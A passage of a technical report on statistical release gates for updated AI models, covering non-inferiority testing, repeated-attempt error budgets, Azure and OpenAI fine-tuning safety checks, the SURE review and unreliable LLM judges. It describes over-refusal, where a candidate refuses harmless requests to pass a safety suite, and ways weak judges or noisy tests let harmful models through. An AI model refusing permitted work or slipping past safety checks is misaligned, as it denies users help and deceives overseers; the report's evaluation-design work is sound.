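An Acceptance Card reports the loss in a model's ordinary accuracy but doesn't limit it, so a recipe that ruined that accuracy could still get a full pass. Konrad and colleagues leave it to users to add a minimum accuracy, which a release gate would need.

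## Certifying an upgrade: no detected harm is not proof of no harm

A minimum accuracy requirement blocks a candidate that performs badly overall, but a candidate can meet it and still be worse than the incumbent for some users. Zhang and colleagues work out what evidence is needed to certify that a candidate is not much worse for any group of users.

The test has predefined slices, such as one language or one task. For each slice, D is the candidate's average score minus the incumbent's over all the questions of that kind that users might ask. If D is −0.20, the candidate is 20 percentage points worse. The gate's owner sets a tolerance ε for each slice before seeing any results. A candidate is acceptable if D is at least −ε on every slice.

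A test can only estimate D, and the estimate D̂ has a standard error σ. A gate can compare D̂ with the tolerance in three ways.

| Rule | Releases the candidate if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε | The measured drop is within the tolerance |
| No detected harm | D̂ + 1.645σ ≥ −ε | The test hasn't shown that the drop exceeds the tolerance |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − 1.645σ ≥ −ε | The test has shown that the drop is within the tolerance |

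The factor 1.645 sets the error rate at 5%. This is the chance that the second rule refuses a candidate exactly at the tolerance, and the chance that the third rule releases one.

### A candidate that is 20 points worse

Zhang and colleagues give an example with D = −0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. A test with about 26 questions would have that standard error if the two models disagreed on 30% of them.

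Under the no-detected-harm rule, the candidate passes if D̂ is at least −0.05 − 0.1645, or about −0.214. Its true difference from the incumbent is −0.20, so the chance of release is about 0.558. Under non-inferiority, D̂ must be at least −0.05 + 0.1645, or about 0.114. The candidate would have to look about 11 points better than the incumbent when it is really 20 points worse, so the chance of release is only about 0.00083.

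The same formulas show what happens when the test gets noisier.

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.1% | 9% | under 0.001% |
| 10 points | 7% | 56% | 0.08% |
| 20 points | 23% | 81% | 0.8% |
| 40 points | 35% | 90% | 2% |

Using a quarter as many questions doubles the standard error, which could raise this candidate's chance of release under the no-detected-harm rule from 9% to 56%. As noise increases further, the chance approaches 95%, however bad the candidate is. The rule therefore fails open, because a test that provides almost no information nearly always leads to release. Under non-inferiority, the chance of releasing an unacceptable candidate never exceeds 5%, regardless of noise.

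Non-inferiority testing comes from drug trials. The US FDA's 2016 guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, covers its use when a company can't run a trial designed to show that a drug is superior. Medical researchers have often treated a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence instead. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. Of these, 67% made the claim after a test failed to show a difference, and only 23% had set a boundary and tested against it. In *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, 7 of 16 articles relied mainly on a non-significant difference.

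Even the right test is meaningless if someone picks the tolerance to suit the result. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed coding models are non-inferior on 542 tasks, with a tolerance of 3 points, and discloses that this tolerance was chosen after the data were seen. That is acceptable for exploratory research, but a release gate that set its tolerance this way would lose its error guarantee.

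### Why every slice can use the full 5%

For one frozen candidate, we do not need to divide the 5% significance level by 32, even though 32 slices mean 32 tests, and the proof is short.

1. Suppose the candidate is unacceptable. Then on at least one slice, say Spanish, its true drop exceeds the tolerance.
2. The gate releases the candidate only if it passes on every slice, so it has to pass on Spanish.
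3. The chance that it passes on Spanish by luck is at most 5%.
4. Passing on every slice can't be more likely than passing on Spanish alone, so the chance of release is also at most 5%.

Releasing the candidate is an error only if at least one slice exceeds its tolerance. The proof uses only one slice, so it holds even if the slices share questions or the errors are correlated.

Zhang and colleagues checked this with simulated scores. The candidate was 2.2 points worse on one slice, just over the tolerance of 2, and 8 points better on the others. Each slice had 512 items, and they ran 20,000 trials for each setting. The table shows how often each rule released this harmful candidate.

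| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority, 5% on each slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Non-inferiority, 5% divided by the number of slices | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse with more slices because this version divides its 5% significance level among them. That reduces false alarms about good candidates, but the gate then needs stronger evidence of harm to reject a candidate.

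The 99.7% figure is for a candidate only 0.2 points over the limit, so the harm in most of those releases would be slight. The rule catches larger losses more often, but still not often enough. In the same setting, by a normal approximation, it would release a candidate that was 5 points worse on one slice about a third of the time. Without the division by 32, it would do so about 3% of the time.

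Spotify applies the same logic to product experiments, where "guardrails" are measures that must not get much worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) proves that guardrail tests need no stricter significance level when all of them have to pass. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of two success measures, either of which can justify a release, and ten guardrails. Dividing a 5% significance level by all twelve measures leaves 0.4% for each test, while dividing it by the two success measures leaves 2.5%.

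Schultzberg counts a release as correct if a success measure has truly improved, even when a guardrail passed by mistake. That argument doesn't carry over to safety, because for most gates a model that became more accurate but stopped refusing harmful requests would be a bad release. The four-step proof covers this case, since refusals can be the slice that exceeds its tolerance.

More slices make it harder for a good candidate to pass. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has an 11% chance of passing all ten. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a candidate that was 1 point better on every slice passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore raise the planned power of each test. With ten guardrails, collecting enough data to give a good candidate a 98% chance of passing each one keeps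 its chance of passing all ten at 80% or more.

### Searching through many candidates

The proof doesn't extend to testing many candidates, because only one of them has to pass the gate. Testing more candidates raises the chance that a bad one gets through, whereas adding slices lowers it.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates, all slightly over the tolerance. When the gate tested each candidate at the 5% level and released any that passed, it made a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Testing each at 0.05% instead (5% divided by 100) reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates had independent scores, whereas checkpoints from one training run tend to make the same mistakes. An uncorrected search through such checkpoints would probably make harmful releases less often, and the correction would be stricter than necessary.

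A team can avoid the correction by choosing one candidate on development data and testing only that one. It can also fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the 5% level, and stop at the first failure. Candidates after the first bad one are tested only if the bad one passes by luck, so the total risk of passing a bad candidate stays at 5%. But a good candidate placed after a bad one usually goes untested.

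### After a refusal

When a candidate fails the gate, the developers normally retrain and try again. Reusing the same questions causes two problems: each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, and the developers may adjust the model to suit questions whose results they have seen.

New questions solve only the second problem. If a team submits five unacceptable candidates and tests each on new questions, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. The 5% guarantee applies to each test separately. To get a guarantee for the whole series, the team needs to plan how to divide the allowed risk among the tests.

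Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe such a plan for systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Attempt number k gets an error rate of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)},$$

which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. However many attempts there are, these rates never add up to more than 5%. Failed and interrupted attempts count too, so a team can't get its budget back by restarting the job. The significance thresholds in Schröder's development gate followed the same sequence.

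Wu and colleagues demonstrated the plan on an image classifier. The first candidate won 3,941 comparisons with the incumbent and lost 954, so the gate promoted it. The second was 0.4 points better on development data, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 on the confirmation images, so the gate kept the incumbent.

The plan becomes very strict with repeated attempts, allowing an error rate of only 0.045% by the tenth. In one of Wu and colleagues' synthetic settings with at most 512 observations, their test detected a modest improvement 29% of the time at the 5% level but only 5% of the time at the tenth attempt's level. No valid test could have detected it more than 15% of the time at that stricter level with that much data, so the remedy would be to use more questions.

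New questions can be expensive, especially in medicine, where specialists have to label them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) shows how to reuse a test set safely. The developer learns only whether the gate approved each model. Because each submission can depend on the earlier decisions, the developer could submit any of 1,023 models over ten attempts. Dividing a 5% error budget equally among them would leave about 0.005% for each. The paper's methods recover much of the statistical power lost this way by passing an approved model's share of the budget to later tests and by accounting for the similarity between successive models.

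### When small accepted losses add up

Under NVIDIA's gate, small accepted losses can add up over many releases, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it with a diagnostic model judged on how many sick patients it finds and how many healthy ones it clears. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. With a tolerance of 5 points, each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but after eight updates both measures would be 5 points lower.

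A gate that compares every update only with the original model also works poorly. In a second simulation, the models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and improved. This gate did worst, because later models could lose much of what they had gained and still beat the original. The policies that did well in both simulations require a candidate to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. They test against the oldest first and stop at the first failure, so they don't have to divide the allowed error rate among the comparisons.

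Gao and colleagues designed TRUST, a method of correcting for repeated attempts, for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. TRUST limits the expected share of accepted updates that are worse than the tolerance allows, which is a weaker guarantee than accepting no bad updates. For each candidate, a running score starts at 1 and rises or falls after every question, depending on which version did better. If the allowed chance of wrongly accepting a candidate is 5%, TRUST accepts it when the score reaches 20. An unacceptable candidate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that score, so TRUST can check after every question and stop early.

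The method also has a term that allows for reused questions. The guarantee depends on setting that term high enough, and Gao and colleagues don't say how to work out the right value from data.

In the TRUST experiments, an agent went through 30 rounds of changes on three benchmarks with two models. TRUST's final gain averaged 24.8 points. A greedy gate, which accepted any candidate with a higher score, averaged 23.6, even though nearly half of the updates it accepted were inferior. Those updates caused temporary losses. The largest drop averaged 5 points under the greedy gate and less than 0.1 under TRUST. Customers of a live service would notice the greedy gate's losses, even if they might not matter in an experiment.

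Gao and colleagues tried two much stricter gates based on Wu and colleagues' method. Across all the runs, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three. TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the updates that were real improvements. Its settings were also loose for a product, because the guarantee allowed up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to be at least 10 points worse.

### How many questions a certificate needs

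Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of items that is enough in each slice:

$$n \ge \frac{W^2}{2\gamma^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{K}{\beta}}\right)^2.$$

W is the width of the range of possible differences on one item. If answers score 0 or 1, the difference lies between −1 and 1, so W is 2. The margin γ is D + ε, the distance between the candidate's true change and the limit. K is the number of slices, α is the error rate, and β is the acceptable chance of refusing a good candidate. For a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent, with a tolerance of 5 points, an error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of passing:

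| Slices | Items per slice | Items in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| 8 | 10,700 | 85,000 |
| 32 | 12,700 | 406,000 |

Few teams have that many test questions. The formula is so demanding because it assumes nothing about the scores except their range. If the models disagree on only 10% of items, a test that uses this fact can manage with far fewer. By the usual normal approximation, it needs about

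$$n \approx \frac{6.2 \times \text{discordant share}}{\gamma^2},$$

or 250 items for one slice, and about 520 per slice for eight. The approximation is less reliable when there are few discordant items, so it offers a weaker guarantee. The tolerance has a large effect in either case. With the 1-point tolerance in NVIDIA's examples, one slice would need about 6,200 items instead of 250. If the items come in groups, such as translations of one question, the team also needs a clustered version of the test, which *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides.

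Zhang and colleagues ran into the sample-size problem in their own experiment. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated each digit as a slice and set the tolerance at 3 points. In five runs they trained the network further on only half of the digits, and in five more on all ten. The candidates were blends of the old and new parameters. The gate returned the incumbent in all ten runs, even though the blends in the second set averaged about 95.5% accuracy and the incumbent 94.8%.

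These refusals were inevitable. With about 36 images of each digit, the gate's allowance for error was 41 points, so a candidate had to score 38 points higher than an incumbent that was already above 90%. A less demanding test would also have refused, because a candidate that agreed with the incumbent on all 36 images could still be up to 8 points worse on new ones. Certifying a 3-point tolerance takes at least 99 images per digit, even when the candidate does no worse on any of them. An owner can check before training starts whether a perfect result would pass. If it wouldn't, the team needs more data, fewer slices or a wider tolerance.

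### What pairing saves

A test needs fewer questions when both models answer the same ones. By the normal approximation used above, a test that gave each model its own questions could need up to about 1,240 per model, compared with 250 shared ones. The variance of the difference between two scores is

$$\text{Var}(\text{candidate}) + \text{Var}(\text{incumbent}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\text{candidate}, \text{incumbent}).$$

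The covariance is positive when the models tend to miss the same questions. In the customer-service test with 100 questions, the candidate got 78 right, the incumbent got 70 right, and both got the same 68 right. The two variances are 0.172 and 0.210, and the covariance is 0.68 − 0.78 × 0.70, or 0.134. Pairing therefore lowers the variance of the difference from 0.382 to 0.114. Testing the models on separate sets would require about 3.4 times as many questions per model for the same precision.

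How much pairing reduces variance differs widely. Miller gives an example in which it removes a third of the variance, while Zhang and colleagues constructed one in which it reduces the variance by a factor of 201. A fine-tuned candidate usually shares most of its mistakes with the incumbent, so pairing should help a release gate more than it would help a comparison of unrelated models.

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores can help too. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates the noise from a model's varying answers to the same question from the noise in the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the noise from varying answers, but that is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired test can detect a difference of 11 points between a typical pair of models at about 50% accuracy. A paired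 test can detect 8 points, and a paired test with averaging can detect 2 to 4.

### A test that cannot see the harm

A non-inferiority requirement protects against a noisy test but not against one that can't detect harm, such as a test with a broken judge that labels every answer safe. Medical researchers call a trial's ability to tell an active treatment from an inactive one "assay sensitivity."

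A judge that misses some harmful answers causes a less obvious version of the same fault. Suppose a judge flags half of all harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If the candidate gives harmful answers 6 points more often than the incumbent, the measured rise is only 3 points, which is within a 5-point tolerance. Adding more questions would only make the wrong figure more precise. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a correction for tests that certify a failure rate. People label a small set of answers to measure how often the judge errs, and the gate adjusts its pass mark accordingly.

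A team can also check a test's sensitivity by running it on a model known to be worse. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A gate that tested only the default setting could have certified a model that would behave worse once someone switched off reasoning to save money.

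### When keeping the incumbent does harm

A gate that refuses every change never releases a bad model, but it also blocks improvements. In one of Wu and colleagues' numerical experiments, refusing every change left the system solving 47% of its tasks, while careful testing raised that to 78%. Accepting changes after a quick screening raised it to 76% with about a ninth as many comparisons as careful testing, but most of those runs accepted at least one harmful change.

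An incumbent model can also become worse without changing. If a company rewrites its refund policy, last year's model will give customers the old rules. A paired test on old questions would then favour the incumbent for giving answers that are no longer correct, so the questions need to be recent. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the error rates of the plans for repeated testing also hold only if the data keep coming from the same population.

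The hardest case is an incumbent with a serious fault, such as the model in the waiver example, which discloses other customers' addresses. Suppose it does this in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the company has 50,000 conversations a month, half of them in Spanish. The candidate fixes the fault but scores 1 point lower on 200 Spanish questions. If the models disagree on 10% of those questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the lower limit for D is −1 − 3.7, or −4.7 points. The tolerance allows a drop of only 2 points, so the gate blocks the upgrade.

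Certifying an equally good candidate at that tolerance would take about 1,500 Spanish questions. If collecting them takes two months, the incumbent will reveal about 100 more addresses in that time. Releasing the candidate now would cause about 250 extra wrong answers in Spanish each month if the measured drop is right, and nearly 1,200 at the pessimistic end of its range. Many companies would accept the wrong answers to stop the disclosures, but a statistical test can't settle which harm is worse.

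For urgent releases that repair a serious fault, the company would do better to keep the non-inferiority rule and agree in advance on a wider tolerance than to switch to the no-detected-harm rule. Under the no-detected-harm rule, a release is blocked only if there is evidence of harm, so nobody would have decided how large a loss is acceptable, and a smaller test would allow a larger loss. With a tolerance of 5 points in Spanish, this candidate would pass, and the company would know how large a loss it had agreed to risk.

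## Safety tests of the tuned model: Azure's deployment check and the SURE review

A tolerance for harmful answers is useful only if someone has tested the candidate model for them. The original developer's published safety results can't replace this test because they describe the model before fine-tuning, which can weaken its refusals even when the training data is harmless.

### Why the original safety results don't carry over

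Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises a 2023 study in which researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat on several kinds of data. After training on a few openly harmful examples, both models answered most harmful requests, including requests on subjects the examples didn't cover. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened the models' refusals, though less severely. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed restraints and exposed behaviour the models were already capable of.

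Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the test of fine-tuning on harmless data with newer models. They trained a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests. Every fine-tuned model answered substantially more of them than its original did.

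To find the cause, the researchers had the Llama model answer the same training questions and then trained it on its own answers. This did much less damage, which suggests that the new content weakens refusals more than the training procedure does. A company's support conversations are also new content, so training on them could weaken the model's refusals even if every conversation is polite and lawful.

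Training a model on a narrow fault can also make it misbehave on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated questions. A team that tested only the model's code would have missed this, so a safety test has to include subjects outside the training data. Fraser and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model to reason at length can increase safety risks further.

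### One dataset, different safety scores

Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one Llama model answered 73% of the harmful requests and another 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference came from randomness in the models' answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. Those scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

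A safety result therefore applies to only one checkpoint. If a team loses a candidate that passed and trains a replacement on the same data, the gate should treat the replacement's safety result as missing.

The test should also use the settings that customers will get, including temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The fine-tuned Llama models answered more harmful requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. A gate that tested the Llama models only at zero would have understated the harm.

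A count of answered requests doesn't measure how harmful the answers were. In Fraser and colleagues' examples, two models technically complied with a hateful request, but one response was essentially harmless and the other was highly toxic. A gate could add a separate limit on severely harmful answers, so that a candidate can't offset one by refusing a few mild requests.

### Azure's two checks

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, lets customers fine-tune OpenAI models on their own data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check before training and another before deployment.

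Before training, Azure scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories.

After training, Azure simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and looks for the same four kinds of harm, using the approach Microsoft applies to the original models. If the model gives harmful answers too often, the customer can't deploy it. Azure again names the categories in its message and advises the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job. Microsoft doesn't charge for training if either check fails.

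The second check is necessary because, as the 2023 experiments showed, a model can stop refusing harmful requests after training on data that a content filter would pass. The first check can prevent a wasted training run but may block legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) describes a classifier that needed violent text among its training examples. Her organisation had permission to change Azure's content filters, but the fine-tuning job still failed. Microsoft sets the limits for both safety checks, and customers can't change them.

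Fixed limits prevent a team in a hurry from lowering the pass mark. But the page doesn't give the limits or the number of test conversations, so customers can't calculate how often a bad model would pass by chance. They see only whether the model can be deployed and, if not, which categories it failed.

Azure runs the second check before it makes the model available, so customers can't forget to run it. When someone pauses a job, Microsoft likewise creates a deployable checkpoint only after a safety evaluation. The safety page doesn't cover what happens if the evaluation crashes, so it is unclear whether the check fails closed.

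### What a pass on Azure leaves open

The safety page names GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft's fine-tuning guide lists more models, including the GPT-4.1 family and several from other developers, such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The guide's rule about paused jobs suggests that other OpenAI models also get a safety evaluation. Neither page confirms that models from other developers get one, so customers should not assume they do.

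Many harms fall outside the four categories. The customer-service model that discloses other people's addresses could pass, because disclosing an address isn't violent, sexual, hateful or related to self-harm. Microsoft offers tests for leaks of sensitive data, for agents that take prohibited actions, and for attacks hidden in documents that a model reads. The safety page doesn't list these as part of the deployment check, so customers need to run them separately.

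The check also doesn't compare the candidate with the incumbent, so a candidate can be much worse and still pass, as with Picochat's pass marks. Azure keeps only the final verdict, so a customer who wants a paired comparison must give both models the same prompts and save the answers.

### OpenAI's own service

OpenAI has a similar check, described in *Supervised fine-tuning*. It tests the fine-tuned model in 13 categories and blocks deployment if too many examples fail in any one.

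| | Azure | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fails if harmful content exceeds a set severity | Fails if too many examples violate usage policies |
| Fine-tuned model | Simulated conversation, four categories | Test examples in 13 categories |
| Who sets the limits | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| What the customer sees after a failure | The failed categories | The failed categories, with results in the job's record |

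OpenAI's categories include the handling of sensitive data and advice on illegal acts. A model that explained how to shoplift would count against OpenAI's limit for illicit advice, but might not fall under any of Azure's four categories. OpenAI still tells customers to run their own tests for their particular use.

Customers have reported confusing results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer described retraining a model on an old dataset with the same settings and seed. The earlier model had passed the safety check, but the new one failed, and the customer had no way to tell whether the model, the test or the pass mark had changed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer's training file failed although OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged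 nothing in it. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the checks are wrong.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

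A provider can also change the system around a model after someone has tested it. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examines public documents from seven model developers and six hosting companies. An outsider could not fully connect a published safety evaluation to the system users receive for any of the 13. A customer should record the exact model version with each safety result, and repeat the tests when the provider announces a change.

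### How SURE reviews an update

SURE fixes more of the test in advance. Han and colleagues designed it to review updates to language models that serve the public. The old and new models answer the same frozen set of safety prompts, and SURE requires a declared judge policy for how answers get their labels. An exact paired test then compares the two models' labels prompt by prompt.

The review returns RELEASE, BLOCK or ESCALATE. A fail-closed script should promote the candidate only after RELEASE and keep the current model in place while someone handles an escalated case. SURE also produces an audit card with the paired counts, the assumptions behind the judge policy, the gate's sensitivity and a comparison with human labels.

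The SURE abstract doesn't state which hypothesis the gate tests. Its description of a gate that "rejects" would fit a test that blocks the update only when there is significant evidence of a decline in safety. RELEASE would then mean only that the test had not detected a decline. Suppose the candidate gives harmful answers to four prompts that the incumbent handled safely, and repairs none. Four differences are too few for significance at the 0.05 level, so this gate would not block the candidate, whereas a non-inferiority gate might. A team that adopts SURE should state in its policy which of these tests the gate uses.

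Han and colleagues tested the gate on ten pairs of models with 12 policies, each using a single judge. The gate blocked the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Using a different paired test changed only one of 96 decisions. The number of judges that led to a block ranged from 0 to 11 of the 12, depending on the model pair.

That range alone could reflect differences between the updates, some of which may have been safe and others harmful. But if all 56 rejections were blocks, the total shows that judges disagreed. No pair had more than 11 blocks, so at least six pairs must have had one or more. For each of those pairs, at least one judge would have blocked the update and at least one would not. A team free to choose its judge after seeing the results could often have found one that approved the update. Declaring the judge in advance prevents this, but doesn't show that the judge is reliable.

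### A judge can be stable and still tell you nothing

Han and colleagues had five people label 300 cases in a blinded audit. The labelers agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and the statistic corrects for chance. Compared with these labels, some judge policies were "stable-but-uninformative".

The invented table below shows how this can happen. It compares two judges on 300 answers, 30 of which people consider harmful.

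| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict when asked again | 100% | 97% |
| Harmful answers caught | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Safe answers flagged | 0 of 270 | 9 of 270 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 95% |

Judge A labels every answer safe. It is perfectly consistent, but it agrees with people 90% of the time only because 90% of the answers are safe. Youden's index, the share of harmful answers a judge catches minus the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, is 0 for Judge A and about 0.77 for Judge B. It would also be 0 for a judge that flagged every answer.

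A gate should therefore require a minimum Youden's index on human-labelled answers. The labelled set needs enough harmful answers to estimate the detection rate well, and 30 give only a rough estimate. Judge B caught 24 of 30, so the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 61% to 92%.

A judge that detects ordinary harms can still be useless for checking a company's own rules. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges with different definitions of safety. The judges could use new information, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition conflicted with how they already judged safety. For example, if a bank forbids its model to discuss a customer's balance before an identity check, a judge might rate an answer that breaks this rule as harmless. The bank could test for this by having the judge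 rate the same answers with and without the rule.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* used the majority verdict of three language models to label about 280,000 responses from fine-tuned models. All three agreed on only about 22% of the responses, whereas three judges choosing between two labels by coin toss would agree on 25%. The responses came from 15 benchmarks, including some on general knowledge, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on safety alone. Still, a majority vote can make the final labels look much more certain than they are. Agreement can also mislead, because judges may make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports only small gains from using several judges when their errors are strongly correlated.

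The judge policy also has to specify which part of the response to judge. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) had a judge label each model's final answer and, separately, its whole response. In tests of four model versions, each version had between 24 and 43 responses that were labelled safe as a whole but had a final answer labelled unsafe. A gate that used only the whole-response label would have missed them. If users of a customer-service model see only the final answer, the gate should use the label for that answer.

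The audit in the same paper counted empty outputs as safe. An empty output does no direct harm, but it may mean the server crashed. If a release gate used this rule and the candidate's server returned nothing for all 300 harmful requests, the harm rate would be zero and the candidate would pass. A fail-closed gate should count unexplained empty outputs as missing results.

### When the judge's errors depend on the model

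Even a judge with a good record can give misleading results if its errors change with the model. Suppose the incumbent gives 30 harmful answers to 300 requests, and the judge catches 27. The candidate gives 48, but the judge catches only 24 because the candidate has learned from support conversations to open every answer with an apology, which the judge often mistakes for a refusal.

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
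|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 30 | 48 |
| Share the judge catches | 90% | 50% |
| Answers the judge flags | 27 | 24 |

By the judge's count, the candidate is slightly safer. Adjusting for the judge's known 90% detection rate doesn't change that result, because 24/0.9 is about 27, which is still below 30. Rechecking the judge on old labelled answers wouldn't reveal the fault, because the judge still catches 90% of the incumbent's harmful answers.

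Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found errors of this kind in judges of coding agents. Li used three judges to compare 20 pairs of versions on 250 programming problems, making 60 comparisons, and used the results of running the code as the reference. In 32 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, the judge's scores appeared to establish an upgrade that the code tests couldn't confirm. Correcting the scores with error rates from the older version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

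Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, so the same problem could easily arise in safety tests, although a judge may find a harmful answer easier to recognise than a subtle bug. Li recommends having people label current answers from both versions. The judge may not save them much work. In Li's coding study, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 human-labelled tasks narrowed the interval for the comparison by only 5%.

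For a small safety suite, people could label every answer. With 300 prompts and two models, reading all 600 answers would take ten hours at a minute each. The readers should not know which model wrote which answer. For a larger suite, they could read both answers wherever the judge rated the two models differently, plus a random sample of the rest, because the judge may have missed harmful answers from both models.

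### What five clean trials can miss

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes running each safety case three to five times and counting it as passed only if every trial succeeds. For safety rules, a trial also counts as a failure if the judge can't reach a conclusion.

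Five trials still miss many intermittent faults. If a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt 10% of the time, and the trials are independent, the chance that none of the five reveals it is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

The test is more likely to miss the fault than to find it. If customers send that request 20 times a month, the company should expect about two harmful answers.

| True failure rate on one prompt | Chance of 5 clean trials | Chance of 30 clean trials | Chance of 300 clean trials |
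|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 4% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 95% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97% | 74% |

A team needs to run the prompt 29 times to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in 10% of runs. After five clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

A fault that affects many prompts is easier to catch. If a model fails 10% of the time on each of 50 similar requests, trying each one once leaves only a 0.5% chance of missing the fault. A team with a limited budget should therefore start with many different prompts, then use its remaining trials to repeat those where a failure would do the most damage. Repeating a prompt at temperature zero adds little if the model nearly always gives the same answer.

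Requiring every trial to pass becomes very strict as the suite grows. With 300 prompts and five trials each, a model that fails once in 1,000 answers has only about a 22% chance of passing them all. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would raise about 15 false alarms, so nearly every good candidate would fail. Zero tolerance makes sense for a short list of severe harms, if a person checks each flagged answer before it counts as a failure. For other harms, the gate can set a maximum failure rate and limit how much worse the candidate may be than the incumbent.

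### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. Developers can push a candidate toward refusing everything by adding refusal examples after it fails a safety test. Such a model would not help customers, including those who ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen app or what a thief could do with a stolen card number.

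The test therefore needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. In this invented result, adding refusal examples fixed one problem and created another:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 294 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Similar harmless requests answered | 190 of 200 | 130 of 200 |

A gate that checked only the first row would promote the candidate. Adding the second row, with a tolerance of 5 points, would block it, because the candidate's rate of helping with harmless requests is 30 points lower. Neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's description of its safety check mentions a test for excessive refusals, so customers have to add one.

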